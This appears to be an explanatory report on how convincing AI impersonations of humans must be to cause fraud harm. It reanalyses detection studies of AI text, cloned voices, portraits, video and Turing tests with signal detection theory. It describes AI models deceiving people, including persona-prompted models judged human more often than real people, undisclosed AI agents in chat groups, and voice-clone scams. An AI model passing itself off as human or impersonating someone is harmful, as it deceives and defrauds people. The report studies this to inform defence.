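# How convincing must an AI impersonation of a human be to cause harm?

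## What does passing as human mean, and how is it measured?

AI impersonation means presenting an AI system's output as coming from a human, either an unspecified one or a particular person. The output can be a chat message, a voice on the phone, a portrait on a dating profile or a face in a video call. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that fraudsters have used such impersonations of company executives and family members to persuade victims to transfer money. An impersonation passes when a given observer, under given conditions, takes it for human or for the person it imitates.

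People disagree about how convincing an imitation must be to cause harm. On what might be called the threshold view, the danger begins when fakes are fully indistinguishable, meaning that observers who have been warned, want to catch them and have time to look still do no better than chance. Until then, on this view, careful people can protect themselves. On the first-glance view, an impersonation only has to survive the brief, unsuspecting attention people normally give a message, call or picture, and much of the harm follows once it does. People who hold the threshold view will watch for tests in which observers do no better than chance, and can use the time before then to prepare. If the first-glance view is right, that test result has no special importance and preparations are probably already late.

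### Where the threshold comes from

The wording of the threshold view is recent. In December 2025, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that appear to show something real), published *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025). Lyu declared that voice cloning, which produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Lyu wrote that a few seconds of recorded speech are now enough to make a clone with natural rhythm, pauses and breathing noise. Lyu gave no error rate and used "indistinguishable" to mean indistinguishable to ordinary people, which is a looser standard than full indistinguishability. Parts of the article also fit the first-glance view. Lyu judged fakes already good enough to fool non-experts in low-resolution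 video calls and on social media, where attention is fragmented, and noted that deepfakes had done harm before people had a chance to realise what was happening.

Loth (2026), in *The Indistinguishability Threshold*, a dissertation on AI-generated disinformation, uses nearly the same phrase and ties it to the finding that people's accuracy at detecting AI-written news converges on about 50%, whatever their age or digital literacy. In a related experiment, *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that judgments about who or what had written a news text were right 47.8% of the time when made within 34 seconds and 56.4% of the time when made more slowly, a difference they treat as exploratory. If the difference holds up, the 50% figure is less firm, because the same texts would pass the threshold for readers who judge quickly but not for those who take longer.

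The idea that an imitation can pass without being perfect is much older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator puts typewritten questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The machine therefore has to mislead interrogators only as often as a man does, which is not every time.

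In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Present systems far exceed that threshold. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants took a language model for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

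Turing distinguished this partial threshold from success in an unrestricted test. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), also replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that had to judge many times and sometimes faced a real man. A juror therefore could not always be right simply by answering "machine" every time.

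### Passing as whom, and to what effect

Passing as a human is different from passing as a particular person. An invented face on a fake profile doesn't have to resemble anyone, so an observer can only check whether anything looks wrong. A parent who hears a clone of their daughter's voice can compare it with years of memories, although worry may also lead them to overlook flaws. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London tested the two cases separately. The university's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes how they compared human recordings both with clones of real speakers and with synthetic voices that had no human original. Imitating a particular person can also involve more than copying their voice or face. Lyu expects imitations to move from resembling someone to behaving like that person over time, which is harder to fake and gives a close relative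 a better way to check who they are dealing with.

Passing as human also doesn't guarantee belief or obedience. Someone may accept that a person at the bank wrote an email and still think its contents are false, or think they are true and do nothing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) measured passing and belief separately in *Can Humans Tell?*, giving readers one slider for whether a human or a machine had written a text and another for whether the news in it was legitimate or fake.

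Whether people trust an AI can also be separate from whether they can identify it as one. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member online groups that worked together by text. In the groups with one AI agent and two humans, people did no better than chance at identifying either the supportive agents or the contrarian ones. Yet across the whole experiment, they gave the supportive agents an average trust rating of 5.57 out of 7 and the contrarian ones 4.87. The agents' manner affected trust even where people did not notice that they were AI, which matters for fraud because a fraudster needs the victim's trust.

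### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

The simplest measure of passing is accuracy, the share of items that judges correctly label real or fake. Experimenters often show equal numbers of each, so that guessing gives 50%, the chance level. But accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting a fake and rejecting something real. A judge in such an experiment scores 50% either by calling everything real, which lets every fake through, or by calling everything fake, which stops every fake but also turns away every honest caller. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of fakes. If 1 call in 100 is fake, a judge who labels them all real is right 99% of the time but catches no fakes.

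Some actual judges come close to these extremes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 AI models to sort real photographs from AI-made portraits. Llama 4 Maverick recognised 98.5% of the real photographs but caught only 9.1% of the fakes made by ChatGPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of all the fakes but recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs. Their overall scores were similar, at 58.3% and 64.0%, even though they made mostly opposite errors.

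Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, deals with this by starting from two rates. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the observer calls fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the observer calls fake. The theory assumes that every item leaves an impression of fakeness somewhere on a scale. Fakes leave stronger impressions on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the observer calls fake whatever falls above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias is the observer's leaning towards one answer, and it depends on where the cut-off lies. In symbols:

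d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A judge with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.68 and a bias, c, of zero. If the same judge grows reluctant to accuse anyone and raises the cut-off, hits could fall to 50% and false alarms to about 4.6%. The d′ is still 1.68 because the judge can distinguish fakes from humans as well as before, but half of the fakes now get through, up from one in five.

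A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell fake from real. In a study by Yan and colleagues, participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of 0.117, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A computer classifier could nevertheless tell the two apart with high accuracy from the way they had conversed, while people relied on other cues, such as how fast a teammate replied. A claim that an AI is indistinguishable from a human should therefore specify the observer.

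Separating discrimination from bias also helps in judging whether a defence works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that showed participants 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in bias was small and statistically insignificant, so they had become better at telling the two kinds of image apart and had not simply learned to answer "AI" more often, as the uneven mix might have taught them to do. Outside such training, people usually lean towards answering "human". Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) tended to classify what they saw as human-made, especially social media posts.

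A single percentage can mislead for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. If those listeners also accepted 80% of genuine recordings, their d′ was zero. If they accepted 98% of genuine recordings, it was about 1.2, and they could hear a difference but seldom acted on it. The would-be victim is in much the same position in both cases, but the clones are indistinguishable from genuine recordings only in the first.

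### From passing to harm

A simple expression connects these measures with damage:

expected harm = people contacted × share who do not reject the imitation before acting × share of those who then act × average loss each

In a hypothetical fraud, software calls 10,000 people, 60% of them do not reject the voice, 1% of those pay, and each loses $2,000. The total loss is $120,000. A voice that nobody rejected would raise it to $200,000. A poor voice that only 10% of people did not reject would produce the same loss if the software called 100,000 people. Voice quality is one of four factors in the total, and the share of people who do not reject the voice cannot exceed 100%, while the number of calls has no such limit.

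The expression doesn't show that its factors may move together, since a better clone could also raise the share of people who pay. It also covers only harm that works by deceiving the people contacted, and some content needs no deception. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI-generated child sexual abuse material does harm even when everybody knows it is synthetic. For fraud, though, the expression turns the dispute into one about how expected harm changes as the imitation improves from crude to perfect. Holders of the threshold view expect harm to stay low until the imitation is nearly perfect and then jump. Holders of the first-glance view expect harm to start rising at a much lower quality, with the last improvements adding comparatively little.

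Signal detection theory suggests why harm could start to rise even when impersonations are not very convincing. People who answer real calls all day cannot treat many of them as fraud. The table applies the formula for d′ to two observers, one with no bias toward either answer and one who is willing to doubt only 1 genuine caller in 100.

| Observer's sensitivity (d′) | Fakes that get past an even-handed observer | Fakes that get past an observer who doubts 1 genuine caller in 100 |
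|---|---|---|
| 3 (crude fake) | 7% | 25% |
| 1.68 | 20% | 74% |
| 1 | 31% | 91% |
| 0 (perfect fake) | 50% | 99% |

For the trusting observer, most of the increase comes as d′ falls from 3 to 1, while the fake is still clearly imperfect to an unbiased observer. Lowering d′ from 1 to 0, where the fake is perfect, adds only eight percentage points. Even the trusting observer judges whether each call is real, which an unsuspecting person may not do.

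Defenders of the threshold view can reply that many deceptions have to survive more than one look. Suppose a target gets ten independent chances to notice, and the impostor gets past each one 80% of the time. The impostor then survives all ten only about 11% of the time. If the figure for each chance rises to 99%, the impostor survives all ten about 90% of the time. With repeated chances, a modest improvement in the impersonation can therefore raise its overall success sharply, which is close to a threshold effect. This might well apply to a video that thousands of strangers examine, any of whom can raise the alarm, or to a fake employee who has to keep up the act for months. A frightened parent on a ten-minute call gets fewer chances, and they aren't really independent, because a parent who has accepted the voice in the first few seconds may stop listening for flaws.

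## How well do people recognise AI text, voices and images when asked to?

In most experiments on AI impersonation, researchers warn participants that some items are fake, show them texts, recordings or pictures, and ask which came from a machine. The warning makes participants more alert than someone answering an ordinary phone call. But they also have less to go on, because they usually judge strangers and they can't ask questions or ring back.

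### Pooled results

*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which several later studies take as their starting point, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%. People did best with audio, at 62%, followed by video at 57%, images at 53% and text at 52%. The title reflects the fact that all the margins of error include 50%, but some of them are wide. The interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, which is compatible with both guessing and fairly good detection. Participants had only a 39% chance of correctly identifying a fake. Since their overall accuracy was above 50%, they must have recognised most of the genuine items, which suggests that they tended to answer "real" when unsure.

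People are only slightly better than chance at telling real faces from deepfakes, even though human perception is unusually good with faces. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) analysed 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, almost the same as in the earlier analysis, but this estimate was precise enough to count as better than chance. Accuracy was again higher for real faces than for fake ones. Results varied widely between studies, depending partly on the year of publication and the type of fake.

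*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 but did not average their results because their materials, participants and designs differed so much. Accuracy ranged from 28% for 20 language instructors judging machine translations to 100% for two poetry critics judging poems. Seventeen of the studies found no convincing evidence that people beat chance, and six concluded that they did. Voices were again the easiest to recognise. All three voice results were statistically better than chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

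Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable judges of AI content, but his method of calculating margins of error makes it hard for any score to count as better than guessing. He used the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many items each one judged. With 20 judges, even a score of 65% does not count as better than guessing. Neither do the scores of two admissions raters who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Many of the text studies had 20 judges or fewer, so small samples partly explain the poor results for text.

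### Why averages mix old and new generators

A more basic problem with pooling is that it averages together fakes from very different generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators, most of them released between November 2025 and March 2026, to make silent five-second clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Participants recognised 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections, which rely largely on face swaps and animated talking faces. Accuracy on real videos stayed at about 75% throughout, so the drop came from the fakes and not from a change in how suspicious people were. Averaging the three results for fakes gives 66%, which is well above the rate for the recent generators and below the rate for either older collection.

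Still images show the same effect. In an experiment by Högemann and colleagues that Ramos reviewed, participants identified 63.7% of AI-made images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev.

Reviews also appear long after the fakes they describe were made. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) covered 40 studies, but its search ended in December 2023. Diel and colleagues ended their search in October 2024. Neither review can establish how well people recognise the output of current systems. Finding that out requires looking at individual experiments and checking which generator each one used.

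### Text

Results conflict more for text than for any other medium. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants. Participants rated machine-written and human-written texts almost the same on a slider for origin, and the difference was not significant (p = .38). This held for all six language models tested, including small open models.

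The finding is weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportion, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. A sample that small can't rule out a real difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which would let an unbiased reader be right about 56% of the time. Loth and colleagues also report that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts. That would make more than 5,000 judgments, so at least one of their figures must be wrong.

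*Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues' other experiment on the same platform, found that 504 participants recognised AI-written texts 58.4% of the time, but only 44.6% of the time when the texts reported genuine news. Participants may have taken implausible content as a sign of AI writing. If so, an AI impostor would be harder to detect when its message is mostly true.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model had written the other half to the same headlines. Four readers who never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Five readers who often used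 the models in their writing work caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

The researchers gave the experienced readers no training or feedback. These readers' advantage seems to have come from knowing how the models write. Inexperienced readers grew suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and assumed that people write more grammatically than machines. Experienced readers knew which words and sentence patterns the models overuse, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than the models do.

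Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results, even though five people is a very small sample. After finding one excellent judge in their first group, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar habits, and all of them did about as well. But the skill could fail abruptly when a new model appeared. When OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, four of the five readers kept up with it, while the fifth, who had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, caught only 17% of its articles.

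The conditions also made detection easier. At $2 an article and $15 to $30 an hour, the readers were spending about four to eight minutes on each text, and they had to justify every verdict in a written paragraph. Few people read everyday messages, such as one from their bank, that carefully. Some people could identify text from 2024 models almost without error, so it was not fully indistinguishable from human writing, but it passed with ordinary readers about as often as human writing did. Loth and colleagues used models no newer than these, and the language models of late 2026 are several generations ahead, so it is an open question whether practised readers have kept their advantage.

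### Voices

Researchers have asked listeners two easily confused questions about voice clones: whether two recordings come from the same person, and whether a recording comes from a person at all. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked both in separate experiments, using clones of 220 American speakers made with a commercial ElevenLabs service.

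In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and decided whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time, which is the figure that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*. By comparison, the typical listener answered "same" for every pair of genuine recordings of one person, and for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. While 59% of listeners accepted every genuine pair, only 27% accepted every pair that included a clone. Listeners therefore sometimes noticed a difference between the clone and the real voice, but they accepted most of the clones.

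In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard examples of real and AI-generated voices, then judged single clips as one or the other. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. These figures measure something different from the 80%, because a listener may suspect that a recording is artificial and still find that it sounds just like the person it imitates.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged longer ones more accurately as real or artificial. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) says that listening tests almost always use isolated short sentences, in which a drifting accent or a changing voice is much harder to notice. Such tests probably make clones seem more convincing than they would be over a long call. In the first experiment, though, listeners were more likely to answer "same" when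 the clips were longer, so hearing more of a clone may help people recognise that it is artificial without making them doubt whose voice it is.

The largest voice study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), drew on 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but trust real speech less.

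Calculated from those rates, d′, a signal detection measure of how well listeners tell fakes from genuine speech, fell from about 1.2 to about 0.9. This suggests that listeners kept catching fakes at the old rate only because they had become more suspicious, which also made them mistake more genuine speakers for fakes. Part of the change may come from the recordings, which differed between the two versions of the game. Detection also varied by generator. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for an impostor to use, but 75% to 77% of those from some other types of system.

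Results from other voice studies vary widely around these figures. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier research and puts most accuracy results between 60% and 80%, but some are much lower. In one study, participants identified a cloned voice as fake only 37% of the time even though they knew the professor it imitated, so familiarity with a speaker does not guarantee protection. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a small test using recordings of scam calls. Listeners got 132 of 352 judgments right (37.5%), and their sensitivity, or ability to tell real voices from artificial ones, was about zero. With an even mix of real and artificial clips, zero sensitivity would have produced a score near 50%. The lower score therefore suggests that the mix was uneven and listeners favoured one answer, and is not evidence that people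 perform worse than chance.

Announcements can also go further than the research behind them. Queen Mary University of London claimed that AI voices are now indistinguishable from real ones, based on a paper by Lavan and colleagues with a more cautious title, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). They found that listeners tended to call voice clones human and, under certain conditions, could not reliably tell them from real voices. Unlike some studies of faces, they found no general tendency to judge the artificial voices more human than the real ones.

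### Images

Two experiments with pictures of people, both using 2025 generators, got very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell Midjourney v7 images from photographs and were right 53.8% of the time. In the human study that Kim and colleagues used as a benchmark for AI models, 1,667 adults tried to tell real portraits from versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 and were right 85% of the time.

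The choice of fakes probably explains much of the gap. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post AI portraits do the same. The other study used only two generators to recreate particular photographs, so participants had only two styles to learn. They also had four practice trials with feedback, which may have shown them what to look for. Pavão recruited volunteers largely through his personal and professional networks, and they were probably more familiar with AI than the public, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their low score.

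In Pavão's test, participants judged the easiest image correctly 87% of the time and the most deceptive only 26% of the time. A fraudster needs only one good portrait for a fake profile, so accuracy on the most deceptive images matters more than average accuracy.

### Video

Video has improved fastest, and the newest experiments focus on it. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person watched nine real and nine artificial videos, without sound. They were right 62.5% of the time, with a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "artificial". Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%.

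In a smaller experiment, recognition depended heavily on how the clips were generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI, graphics or video. Viewers recognised as artificial 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. There were only six clips of each kind, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have changed a result substantially. Viewers called 57% of the artificial clips artificial and 64% of the real ones real, so they answered "real" slightly more often overall, although Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that a video is synthetic. Natural scenery was the only kind of genuine footage that viewers often rejected, and they recognised 48% of it as real.

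In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 reviewers recognised AI-generated footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Each fake started from the first frame of a real video, so part of what the reviewers saw was authentic. They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones, and every reviewer did better on the open-source fakes. Fakes from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 were the hardest to recognise, at 40.7%. The reviewers also labelled 22.8% of the real footage as generated. Each reviewer made well over 2,000 judgments, far more practice than members of the public get, although nothing suggests that they received feedback.

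Results are more encouraging for face swaps, in which software replaces the face in an otherwise real video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 automated detectors. On clips from YouTube, people averaged 74.3% and detectors 61.0%. On phone recordings of people doing ordinary things at home, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%, barely above chance. The human scores are close to those that Shykula and colleagues found for older kinds of fake. Although the paper appeared in March 2026, its results are for face swaps, and people's advantage over detectors may not extend to videos generated entirely by AI.

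In other tests, software did better than people. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of the recordings in their game, compared with 68.7% for people. In Kim and colleagues' test of portraits, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% in July 2026, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Both tests used fairly uniform, clean material. On the new videos in *DF26*, several detectors trained on older fakes performed close to chance, so outdated experience is a problem for machines as well as people.

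None of these experiments tested a video generator released in the second half of 2026, so the most recent evidence covers systems that are at least several months old. The trend within *DF26* suggests that scores will be lower for newer systems.

### What makes some judges better

Training helps, but usually only modestly. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that used measures such as feedback, help from AI or exaggerated versions of the fakes, and Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. It stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

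The intelligence analysts' improvement after a course, described earlier, is more persuasive than most training results because *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* used pairs of real and AI-made images that matched the same written description. Participants could not succeed merely by learning that certain subjects were more often fake. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices without making their answers more accurate. Somoray and colleagues also found mixed results from earlier attempts at training.

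The very large advantage of Russell's expert readers came from long experience with the particular systems whose writing they judged. General expertise helps less. In Müller and Choong's study, people who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills were about four percentage points better than everyone else at recognising AI voices. In the portrait experiment, accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. Müller and Choong found no such trend for voices, but few older people played their game, so this is only weak evidence that age makes no difference.

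Confidence is a poor guide to how well someone can recognise AI content. The four inexperienced readers in Russell's study rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 while performing almost at random, and the experts rated theirs only slightly higher, at 4.4. In Xue and colleagues' study, participants expected beforehand to judge 62% of the videos correctly, and on average they did. But they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those whose confidence most exceeded their accuracy were more inclined to judge a video human-made, and people who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. People who feel able to spot fakes may therefore be more likely to mistake one for a human-made video.

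*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments in which people were worse at telling real political speeches from fake ones when they had only a transcript than when they could also hear or see the speaker. Most of the new video experiments removed the sound (Xue, Sarfraz and Shykula and their colleagues), although people have tended to do best with voices. Viewers might recognise more of the same fakes with the sound on, particularly if the speech and the lips did not match. Adding sound does not always help, however, as the same survey notes that a fake speech was harder to recognise when it had a synthetic voice than when a voice actor performed it.

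Several people's combined judgements can be much more accurate than one person's. Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings each video received, about six on average, and gave more weight to the more accurate judges. Accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on the YouTube clips and from 78% to 93% on the home recordings. Combining ratings works when people make different mistakes, but not when a fake misleads nearly everyone, and it can't help someone who takes a call alone. The results support the earlier argument that a fake is harder to pass off as real in a public video than in a private message.

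### What a near-chance score means

A detection rate of about 50% is chance only if people call real items fake equally often, though reports often describe it as chance without that condition. Participants in a study by Shykula and colleagues recognised 52.6% of the new fakes and called only 24% of the real videos fake, so they did better than chance, although the paper is subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. The table uses the formula for d′ to put the main results on one scale.

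| Judges and material | Fakes recognised | Real items called fake | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues: articles, frequent users of language models | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Kim and colleagues: portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Shykula and colleagues: speaking videos from recent generators | 53% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Barrington and colleagues: voice clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
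| Müller and Choong: voices from commercial services | 61% | 36% | 0.6 |
| Liang and colleagues: crisis videos from Seedance 2.0 | 41% | 23% | 0.5 |
| Pavão: hand-picked Midjourney images | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: Veo 3 videos from written descriptions | 43% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Russell and colleagues: articles, inexperienced readers | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |

These values are rough because they come from averages over many judges, and some individuals will have been considerably more sensitive. Recent commercial voices and most of the recent videos fall between 0.5 and 0.8, as does the 0.66 that Xue and colleagues calculated, so people can tell such fakes from real items to some extent. Only the bottom three rows show performance close to guessing, and in two of them the researchers had selected the most convincing fakes from a larger number of attempts.

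A weak ability to tell fakes from genuine callers gives little protection to someone who has to trust most callers. In the model from the previous section, an observer with a d′ between 0.5 and 0.8 who doubts only 1 genuine caller in 100 would miss between 94% and 97% of fakes. The same observer would miss 99% of perfect fakes. By this calculation, current AI voices and videos already fool a trusting person almost as often as indistinguishable ones would, which favours the first-glance view.

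The results at the top of the table support the threshold view in a different way. A test of full indistinguishability would have to give observers time and a reason to try, and few of these experiments come close to that. Pavão's participants spent an average of seven seconds on each image. The readers in Russell's study were experienced, were paid and had time, and they were almost always right. A bank, newsroom or employer that can use such judges, or combine several opinions, may still catch fakes that individuals accept. How long this lasts depends on the generators, because the judges rely on recognising particular patterns that a new model may not produce.

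Average scores also don't account for an impostor's ability to choose the most convincing fakes. Of the roughly 16,000 generated videos that Liang and colleagues showed reviewers, 633 (about 4%) fooled all five people who judged them. A generator that usually fails to fool people can still produce some fakes that almost nobody rejects.

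## How long can an AI pass as human in conversation?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, people judged something finished, such as an article, a clip or a portrait. In a conversation, they can ask questions and follow up odd answers, and every reply is another chance for the AI to make a mistake. On the threshold view, careful people should catch an imperfect imitation this way. Turing tests measure whether they do, using judges who know they may be talking to a machine.

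### The three-party test

In the version of the test that Turing described first, an interrogator questions two hidden respondents at once. Jones and Bergen ran this version online for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each game had a human interrogator and two witnesses, one human and one AI, who both tried to seem human and could not see each other's conversations. The interrogator used a split screen that looked like a messaging app, sent the first message in each conversation, and exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with each witness. The software delayed the AI's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which witness was human and explained why. Participants played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness, and did not find out whether they had been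 right.

The participants were 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Another 205 people from Prolific later played games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. An AI's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so it would be 50% if interrogators were guessing.

| AI witness | 5 minutes, students | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
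|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt (2025) | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt (2025) | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt (2024) | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot (1960s) | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona (2024) | 17% | 25% | not tested |

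Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56% when the models had a persona prompt, which told them to adopt the character and style of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1, although both models were still instructed to convince the interrogator that they were human. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%.

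In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the gap arises because models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires. This limitation offers little protection against fraud, because a fraudster can write the persona for the model. Jones and Bergen had compared five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the best, so the 73% applies to a carefully chosen persona. The human witnesses were not given one, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same persona.

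### What a failing score means

GPT-4o's win rate of 21% is a clear failure, but it means that in about one game in five, an interrogator who had questioned both witnesses, knowing one was a machine, judged the machine to be the human. Some of these choices were probably guesses. The score would have been the same if 42% of interrogators had guessed and the rest had been right. But an interrogator who has to guess has not detected the machine. Even ELIZA did about as well, and some interrogators chose it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic.

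In the test, exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, and the interrogator has to reject one even if both seem human, so the AI's win rate depends partly on how human the other witness seems. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has nobody to compare them with, doesn't have to choose, and usually expects a human. The win rate therefore doesn't measure the share of people who would believe the AI in everyday life.

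Results look quite different when interrogators judge one witness at a time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* is the title of one such experiment. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. The 54% looks like guessing, but because interrogators accepted real people more often, they could tell the two apart slightly, with a d′ of about 0.34. Signal detection theory gives a way to convert this into the result of a side-by-side choice:

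share of correct choices = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. By this formula, interrogators choosing between GPT-4 and a real person would have picked GPT-4 as the human about 40% of the time.

The same formula can estimate how GPT-4o would do if people talked to it without a human to compare it with. GPT-4o won 21% of its games, so interrogators chose correctly in 79%, which implies a d′ of about 1.14. A judge with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would take GPT-4o for a human about 28% of the time. A judge willing to mistake only 1 real person in 100 for an AI would do so about 88% of the time. These estimates assume that the judge questions GPT-4o as hard as the participants did, which few people do in an ordinary chat. They suggest that a system can fail the three-party test badly and still pass as human with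 most people who have little reason to be suspicious.

Interrogators who picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time did much worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some difference between it and real people and drawn the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, and a later section discusses which statistical result should count as a pass. But such an AI may be more dangerous to a potential victim than a perfect copy of a person, because it fits people's idea of a human better than real humans do.

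### Does more time expose the machine?

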